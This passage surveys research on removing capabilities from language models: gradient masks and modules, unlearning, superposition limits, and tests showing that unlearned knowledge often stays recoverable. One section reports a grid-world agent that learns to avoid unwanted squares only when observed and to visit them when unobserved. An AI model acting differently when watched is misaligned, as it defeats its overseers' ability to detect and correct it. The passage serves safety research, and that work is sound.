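Another setting controls how often core data run with a random module switched on in training. If they never do, the core scores 0.98 alone but 0.87 with a module on, because the unfamiliar module interferes. If they always do, the core scores 0.79 without modules because it has come to rely on them, which was the danger in the small calculation. Intermediate settings give about 0.93 with or without a module.

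Gradient masks let the developer decide which side keeps a shared feature, but they don't eliminate sharing. Some duplication is possible when a module has to learn from little data without help from the core, though the methods work best when the core holds one copy for all modules.

Gradient masks reserve weights for a domain in advance, so no one has to work out afterwards how much of each weight belongs to a circuit. The reserved neurons may write to the residual stream in directions that overlap with those of other neurons, but deleting the reserved neurons still removes exactly their own contribution. Superposition in the stream therefore matters much less here than when someone tries to delete a direction from a finished model.

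### Larger models and missing labels

Roland and colleagues also trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching modules on and off reproduced the performance of five separately filtered models, and the removed domains resisted relearning about as well as in the filtered models. But training a model on the core data, freezing it, and adding a LoRA adapter for each domain did equally well without gradient masks. With complete and accurate labels, masks have no clear advantage at removing capabilities, though the modules combined better than the adapters when several were on at once.

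Missing labels changed the ranking of the methods. In a 400-million-parameter model with half the labels deleted, the removed domains scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or adapters. Roland and colleagues attribute this to absorption but haven't tested the explanation. They also deleted the labels at random, whereas a real classifier misses the documents that look least like its training examples, and a module may absorb those documents least.

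Across seven sizes, from 50 million to five billion parameters, removal became more effective as models grew, compared with an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model's skill at virology comes mostly from general language ability, while a large model learns more that is specific to virology. If so, a module has more to hold as the model grows, which goes against the earlier worry that a larger core would contain more of every domain. However, Roland and colleagues also point out that, in absolute terms, larger models are still better than smaller ones at the capabilities that removal was meant to eliminate.

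These results all measure how well models predict the next word. Nobody has shown that the separation persists through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, and Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, isn't sure it will ever use GRAM in its products. Roland and colleagues also accept that when a dangerous capability overlaps substantially with a useful one, clean separation may be impossible with any method.

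### Routing behaviour instead of knowledge

For such cases, Cloud and colleagues suggest isolating the disposition to use a skill for harm instead of the skill itself. A security researcher and a criminal hacker need many of the same skills, so a module for hacking skill would be hard to isolate. The harmful disposition might be easier, since it can be a small piece of processing that acts on shared features. This fits the possibility that hazardous biology is a harmful combination of ordinary features, with none of its own.

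Cloud and colleagues tested gradient masks on an agent in a small grid with two kinds of target square, one wanted and one unwanted. The training signal showed which kind the agent had reached in only some episodes, and the agent could tell which squares were under observation. An agent trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid unwanted squares when observed and to visit them otherwise. Cloud and colleagues gave their agent two experts, one for each kind of square, and in observed episodes they routed learning to the expert for the kind it had reached. Switching off the unwanted expert then steered the agent towards the wanted squares even when it was unobserved, and this was still useful when only 1% of squares were under observation.

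Masks alone weren't enough here either. Without a learned gate to switch between the experts, the specialisation appeared early in training but on average faded later. The agent still walked onto unwanted squares that lay on the shortest path to a wanted one.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to language models trained with reinforcement learning. The model has a retain adapter and a forget adapter. When a detector flags unintended behaviour in an example, only the forget adapter learns from that example, at double strength to keep the overall training pressure the same.

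Removing an unwanted disposition leaves the skills in place. Another problem, according to Cloud and colleagues, is that other parts of the network then have to act in situations the removed module used to handle, which training never prepared them for. More training could fill this gap, but it could also bring the disposition back.

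## What happens when a capability is removed from an entangled network?

Gradient masks only help developers who decide before training what they may later want to remove. Usually the model has already finished ordinary training, and no part of it is reserved for the unwanted capability. The standard approach is then unlearning, a family of methods that adjust the weights until the model does badly on forget data, while trying to preserve its performance on retain data. The simplest method, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights at each step to raise the loss on the forget data.

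Unlearning can damage capabilities that should stay, or hide the target capability instead of removing it. When features overlap, hiding it is often the easiest way to avoid the damage.

### Removing one of two overlapping features

Suppose features A and B have unit directions $u$ and $v$ with cosine $\rho$ between them. The obvious way to remove B is to delete its direction from the activations. This also deletes the part of A that lies along B, and leaves A with length $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$.

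A different linear edit can remove B and keep all of A. Samanta and colleagues worked out its price. The edit is a matrix $P$ with $Pu = u$ and $Pv = 0$. A's direction splits into a part along B and a part along a direction $s$ at right angles to B:

$$u = \rho\, v + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; s$$

Applying $P$ turns the first term into zero, so $Ps = u/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Since $s$ has length 1, any matrix that meets the two conditions must amplify some input by at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$.

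| Cosine between A and B | Length of A after deleting B's direction | Smallest amplification if A is kept whole |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 7.1 |
| 1 or −1 | 0 | impossible |

The amplification matters because other features also point partly along $s$. The edit amplifies their components along $s$ and rotates them into A's direction, which adds interference whenever A is read. Accepting small errors doesn't help much. If A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.99, an edit that removes B completely and at most doubles the length of any input must still change A by at least 72% of its length.

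For a typical pair of features in a large model, the amplification needed is negligible. The typical overlap of 0.016 between token directions in Liu and colleagues' study requires an amplification of about 0.01%. But removing a domain means removing many directions, and the amplification then depends on the angle between A and the whole space they span. If 1,000 random directions are removed from a layer of 4,096 dimensions, about a quarter of A's squared length lies in that space, and A must be amplified by a factor of at least 1.15. With 3,000 directions, the minimum is 1.9. These figures are for preserving a single feature. Preserving every retained feature at once can be impossible with far fewer directions removed, as in the earlier example of three features in two dimensions.

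### Silencing a feature without removing it

The bound applies to linear edits, and changing the bias before a ReLU can avoid it. For example, two features can share one hidden number in opposite directions, so that A at strength 0.8 gives 0.8 and B at strength 0.8 gives −0.8. The network computes B's output by flipping the hidden number's sign, adding a bias and applying a ReLU. Lowering that bias to −1 makes B's output zero for every strength of B up to 1 and leaves A's output unchanged. But B at strength 0.8 still moves the hidden number to −0.8, so the network still represents B internally.

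Samanta and colleagues tested this in small autoencoders that compress 16 features into four hidden numbers, with A and B in opposite directions. After ordinary training, they froze the weights that write features into the hidden numbers and trained further with an added penalty on B's output. They compared the result with two linear edits on the same 30 models. As before, a detection score of 0.5 is chance level.

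| Edit | Detection of B | Error on A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.020 |
| Deleting B's direction | 0.499 | 0.046 |
| LEACE, a standard linear erasure method | 0.502 | 0.044 |
| Training B's output to stay silent | 0.504 | 0.020 |

Restoring B's old bias in the silenced network brought detection back to 0.815, even though the removal had looked perfect from the network's outputs. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the restored output caught 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

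The recovery is partial because the other features interfere and because A and B cancel when both are present. A alone at 0.3 produces the same hidden values as A at 0.6 with B at 0.3, so no function of the hidden values can distinguish these two inputs.

A larger output alone does not show that a capability has recovered. Replacing B's ReLU with an absolute value increased B's output, but increased it even more on inputs that contained only A. Detection fell to 0.159, far worse than guessing.

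The bias trick worked because the weights that write features into the hidden numbers couldn't change. When Samanta and colleagues let those weights train at full speed during the silencing, the length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to about 0.002. Restoring the bias then gave a detection score of 0.501, and the score of a linear probe on the hidden numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511. The trick also mostly failed in a deeper network whose middle layer kept training, raising detection only from 0.509 to 0.538.

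To find out what had shrunk B's direction, they unfroze the weights of the silenced networks and trained them using only the loss on the other 15 outputs. B's direction still shrank just as much, to 0.0025. When they set B to zero in the training inputs, its direction kept its full length. Training B's output alone shortened B's direction only to 0.176.

This happens because of interference. B is independent of the other features, so its vector in the shared hidden activations is noise to the other outputs and adds an error proportional to the square of the vector's length. Once the loss no longer rewards keeping B, training on the retained outputs gradually removes it.

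This makes superposition less of an obstacle than we would expect from the geometry, if the retain training can update the weights that write the feature. But shared features improve predictions on retain data, so the same training preserves them.

A more flexible probe, built from decision trees, still detected the shrunken trace of B after the silencing, though its score fell from 0.931 to 0.718. Adding noise a tenth the size of the original activations lowered the score to 0.506, so the remaining trace was faint. Samanta and colleagues can measure this because they chose the features themselves, and they don't claim that unlearning in language models proceeds the same way.

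### Hidden knowledge in language models

A capability's absence from a network's output is weak evidence that it was removed. The output looks the same whether the signal is gone, has shrunk, or is cut off by a bias. The difference is harder to measure in a language model, since nobody knows which direction represents each fact.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, tested whether an unlearned model still carried the removed knowledge by copying its activations into the original model, one layer at a time, at the positions where the answer should appear. If the original model could still produce the answer, the activations still carried it. They did the same with a model that had never seen the data to be forgotten, and scaled the results so that 0 means the knowledge is intact and 1 means it is as absent as if the model had never learned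 it.

The score was applied to 150 unlearned versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, made with eight methods. In a separate check, a score of 0.77 best separated models trained on the forget data from models trained without it. Only two of the eight methods scored above 0.77 in their best configurations, as chosen by standard measures.

A method that trains the model to answer "I don't know" had the lowest score, 0.25. One model trained this way averaged 0.076, scoring 0.624 on yes-or-no questions and under 0.05 on every other type, such as names and book titles. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" works as a negation of "yes" but has no relation to a book title, so the training changes only the final output for titles.

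Measured erasure also depends on how the activations are read. For one fact, whose answer was "historical fiction", a fixed readout of each layer gave an erasure score of 0.80, while copying the activations into the original model gave 0.21. Unlearning had moved the representation to where the fixed readout couldn't detect it, but the original model's later layers could still use it. The copying score can understate erasure, because the original model may recover signals that the unlearned model can't use. It therefore measures what remains available to someone with access to the weights.

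*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also concludes that unlearning acts more like suppression than removal. Adding a direction to the activations of an unlearned model restored some of the missing knowledge. Directions derived from English and from Chinese questions worked about equally well, as one would expect if the model stores one copy of a fact for several languages.

### Six models with different amounts of entanglement

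Most studies of collateral damage keep the model fixed and vary the data or the removal method, so they can't isolate the effect of how the model stores its knowledge. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt varied the model instead. They trained six 254-million-parameter language models using the same Wikipedia text and subject groups as Shilov and colleagues' test of SGTM. Biology was again the forget data, and the neighbouring subjects were medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

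The researchers used SGTM to vary how entangled the models were. They trained one model normally and five others with SGTM for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training steps. They did not delete the neurons that SGTM reserves for biology, and the removal methods had no information about them.

To check that the dial worked, they took 1,024 texts from each domain and averaged the final layer's activations over each text. This gives a cloud of points per domain, and three measures show how far apart two clouds are:

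- The Variance Entanglement Score compares the spread inside the clouds with the distance between them.
- The maximum mean discrepancy compares the clouds' average positions after a nonlinear transformation.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to match the other, averaged over many one-dimensional views.

All three showed that more SGTM training pulled biology away from the other subjects. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models form a more entangled cluster (0%, 20% and 40%) and a less entangled one (60%, 80% and 100%). As a control, Wybitul and colleagues measured the distance between the neighbouring subjects and the retain data. This distance should have stayed constant but also grew, though three to four times less. They suspect absorption, because medical and chemical articles contain unlabelled biology.

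They then ran three unlearning methods on every model, with four to six settings per method and five random seeds. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology, especially on words the model predicts confidently, while training normally on retain data. Weight divergence regularisation trains on retain data while pushing all the weights away from their old values. The third method, RMU, disrupts internal activations. They made the comparison at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

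| Method | Damage to retain data in the less entangled cluster, compared with the ordinary model | Pattern across the models |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | Splits into the same two clusters |
| Weight divergence | About 1.3 times lower | Right direction, but the error ranges overlap |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | The 20% model does as well as the less entangled cluster |

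RMU did about a hundredth as much damage to retain data as weight divergence, so its fourfold difference is between very small amounts of damage. The neighbouring subjects are a harder test because they have the most in common with biology and none of the methods included training to protect them. On these subjects, weighted gradient ascent again did about a quarter as much damage in the less entangled cluster. Weight divergence also did less damage there, but the errors overlapped, and RMU showed no clear order between clusters.

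The experiment rules out the data and the removal method as explanations, which earlier work could not do. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed more than entanglement. For example, SGTM concentrates biology in a few neurons, and knowledge stored in one place may be easier to damage.

Another factor is how much biology the models knew to begin with. Shilov and colleagues found that their SGTM model, with a reserved part of the same size, was far behind on biology before they deleted anything. The least entangled models here probably also started with less biology to remove, and measuring each model against its own starting loss only partly corrects for that.

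The result is still the best evidence that entanglement causes collateral damage, but it doesn't show which kind of entanglement is responsible. The clouds could move apart when overlapping directions separate or when biology gets its own copies of common features.

### How far the damage spreads

In ordinary models, removal does the most damage on text close to what was removed. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They removed each set from two open models with seven and eight billion parameters, using three methods, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model predicts a text less well. With gradient ascent on the Llama model, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on other passages on the same topic and 2.4-fold on other topics. The order was the same for both models and all three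 methods, but the size of the increases differed greatly. The two gentler methods raised perplexity on the forget set by at most 65%.

Perplexity can exaggerate how much a model has lost. On multiple-choice questions about the same passages, the Llama model's accuracy fell by 9.3 points for the forget set, 3.6 points for the same topic and 2.9 points for other topics. Accuracy therefore fell nearly as much on unrelated topics as on related ones, and the model still answered 52% of the questions about the forget set correctly.

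Su and colleagues could also predict much of the damage before removing anything, mostly from properties of the texts, such as how similar the forget set was to the passages under test. For gradient ascent on Llama, the predictions explained 57% to 71% of the variation in damage on a topic left out of the fitting. Accidental overlaps between unrelated features shouldn't be predictable from the texts alone, so the result suggests that shared features cause much of the damage, although the predictions also used similarity of length and vocabulary.

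*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves that, in simple linear models, the result of gradient ascent differs most from that of proper retraining on examples whose representations align with the deleted example's. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds that, in language models, unlearning does more harm to retained examples that are closer to the forget set in the model's own representation.

Damage to distant subjects is harder to interpret because it depends so much on the unlearning method. *RippleBench* (2025) arranges about 353,000 questions by their distance from bioweapons topics. After unlearning with ELM, accuracy recovers smoothly with distance. With two other methods, TAR and GradDiff, it drops steeply and stays low at every distance. All three methods removed the same knowledge, so the widespread damage from TAR and GradDiff reflects the methods more than entanglement.

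*Confess What You Know* (2026) examines what happens when developers try to make a model forget things it never learned. The updates meant to remove this unknown material erased nothing but caused most of the loss on retain data. A forget set chosen without checking what the model knows would therefore make the network look more entangled than it is.

Removing a capability can damage related ones, but the choice of method can prevent much of that damage. In one of Cheng and colleagues' tests, an image classifier had to forget aquarium fish, one of five kinds in the broad class "fish". An existing method, DELETE, cut test accuracy on the other four kinds from 80% to 2.8%, but accuracy on unrelated images fell only from 85% to 82%. An average over all retain data would have hidden the loss on the other fish. Cheng and colleagues' own method, which explicitly protects the related images, kept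 78% accuracy on the other fish and left only 2.3% on aquarium fish.

All five kinds of fish share the label "fish", so a network can most easily stop recognising one of them by no longer giving that label. The collapse under DELETE probably reflects this shared output more than any irreversible change to the features. The better method requires knowing in advance which data are related, and a developer who removes hazardous biology won't have a complete list of the related data.

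### Damage to entities nobody asked to remove

In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues measured the damage to a model's knowledge of particular people, products and concepts. They chose a target, removed only other entities that their alignment test counted as superposed with it, and then asked the model what the target is, what category it belongs to and what it is associated with. A second language model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

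Averaged over two models, two unlearning methods and three subject areas, the score of the target, which the researchers had not asked to remove, fell by 0.331, while the scores of unrelated entities fell by 0.082. When the researchers removed the same number of randomly chosen entities instead, the target's score fell by only 0.052. The harm was larger in the Llama model than in the Qwen model. In one case the target's score fell from 0.850 to 0.281, a larger drop than that of the entities the researchers had asked to remove, which fell from 0.787 to 0.382. Some answers were obviously broken. For example, one damaged model repeated the word "known" when asked about Nintendo. More often the model gave a fluent description of something else, which a user could easily miss.

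The random comparison matches the number of requests but not how thoroughly the model forgot them, which weakens it somewhat. It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from superposition and how much from shared features. The names in the aligned pairs share almost no letters (an overlap of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1). Their meanings are closer, at 0.66 on a similar scale, but there is no figure for random pairs to compare that with.

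Results from 30 pairs in the Llama model suggest that the alignment is mostly in how the model represents the bare names. The alignment was 0.9996 for the names alone. When the same names appeared inside questions, it was 0.26, compared with 0.13 for unrelated pairs. So the knowledge itself seems to overlap much less than the names do, though this overlap could still be enough to cause the damage.

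Entanglement also made the damage hard to repair. Li, Zhu and colleagues trained the damaged models to restore the targets while suppressing the requested entities and pushing the two sets of representations apart. In the Llama model, the average target score recovered to 0.778, but the requested entities also partly recovered. The effect was strongest for general facts, where repair after gradient ascent raised their score from 0.377 to 0.590, compared with 0.830 originally. Training only to restore the targets brought the requested entities back even more.

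### Parameters that matter for code

Some capabilities are concentrated in few enough parameters to delete almost completely. Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, looked for the parameters behind coding ability in three open models. They scored each parameter once on program code and once on Wikipedia text by multiplying it by its gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change without it. They then set to zero the parameters that scored in the top 0.5% for code but not for text. As a control, they deleted the same number of other parameters, matched in size, from the same matrices.

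The table gives the scores before and after the deletion, with the control in brackets. HumanEval tests the ability to write working programs, GSM8K to solve maths word problems, and HellaSwag to choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (%) | 62.8 → 0 (59.8) | 38.4 → 0 (32.3) | 48.8 → 0 (47.0) |
| GSM8K (%) | 81.5 → 18.0 (74.5) | 54.0 → 32.0 (39.0) | 68.5 → 55.5 (63.5) |
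| HellaSwag (%) | 78.6 → 68.4 (77.8) | 82.4 → 80.8 (80.4) | 69.2 → 67.4 (66.6) |
| Perplexity on text (lower is better) | 8.3 → 15.3 (9.4) | 6.3 → 7.8 (6.6) | 13.3 → 21.5 (14.9) |

All three models lost their coding ability, and the control shows that the loss of many large weights does not by itself explain this. The researchers chose the parameters using code that included no Python, but HumanEval is a Python test, so the chosen parameters must serve programming in general.

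The other rows show that the separation is only partial. Everyday reasoning lost almost nothing in two models, no more than under the control, but it fell by ten points in Llama-3.1-8B. That model also lost more than three-quarters of its maths score and predicted ordinary text much worse. Kum and colleagues call the region "code-biased rather than code-exclusive". The control did less harm, which doesn't fit the idea that every capability is spread evenly over the network. But mathematics and general text depend on some of the region's weights, even after the researchers excluded those most important for text, so the result doesn't fit a separable module either. Each figure comes from a single run.

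A score of zero on HumanEval also overstates how much the model has lost. HumanEval only credits programs that pass their tests, so a model that still understands programming but makes one mistake in every answer would score zero. Kum and colleagues didn't retrain the models afterwards to see how quickly coding returned, a test that showed much of the apparent removal in other experiments was superficial.

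One study tested whether a region of parameters needed for coding stays important when a model changes. It compressed models or adapted them with LoRA in 21 combinations, and deleting the original region still reduced coding performance to zero or close to it. But a new search of the changed models typically found only about 60% of the original parameters. Deleting only the parameters found in both searches eliminated coding in just four of the 21 cases. Many different sets of weights can apparently disable coding when deleted, so a set that does so need not contain everything the model has learned about coding.
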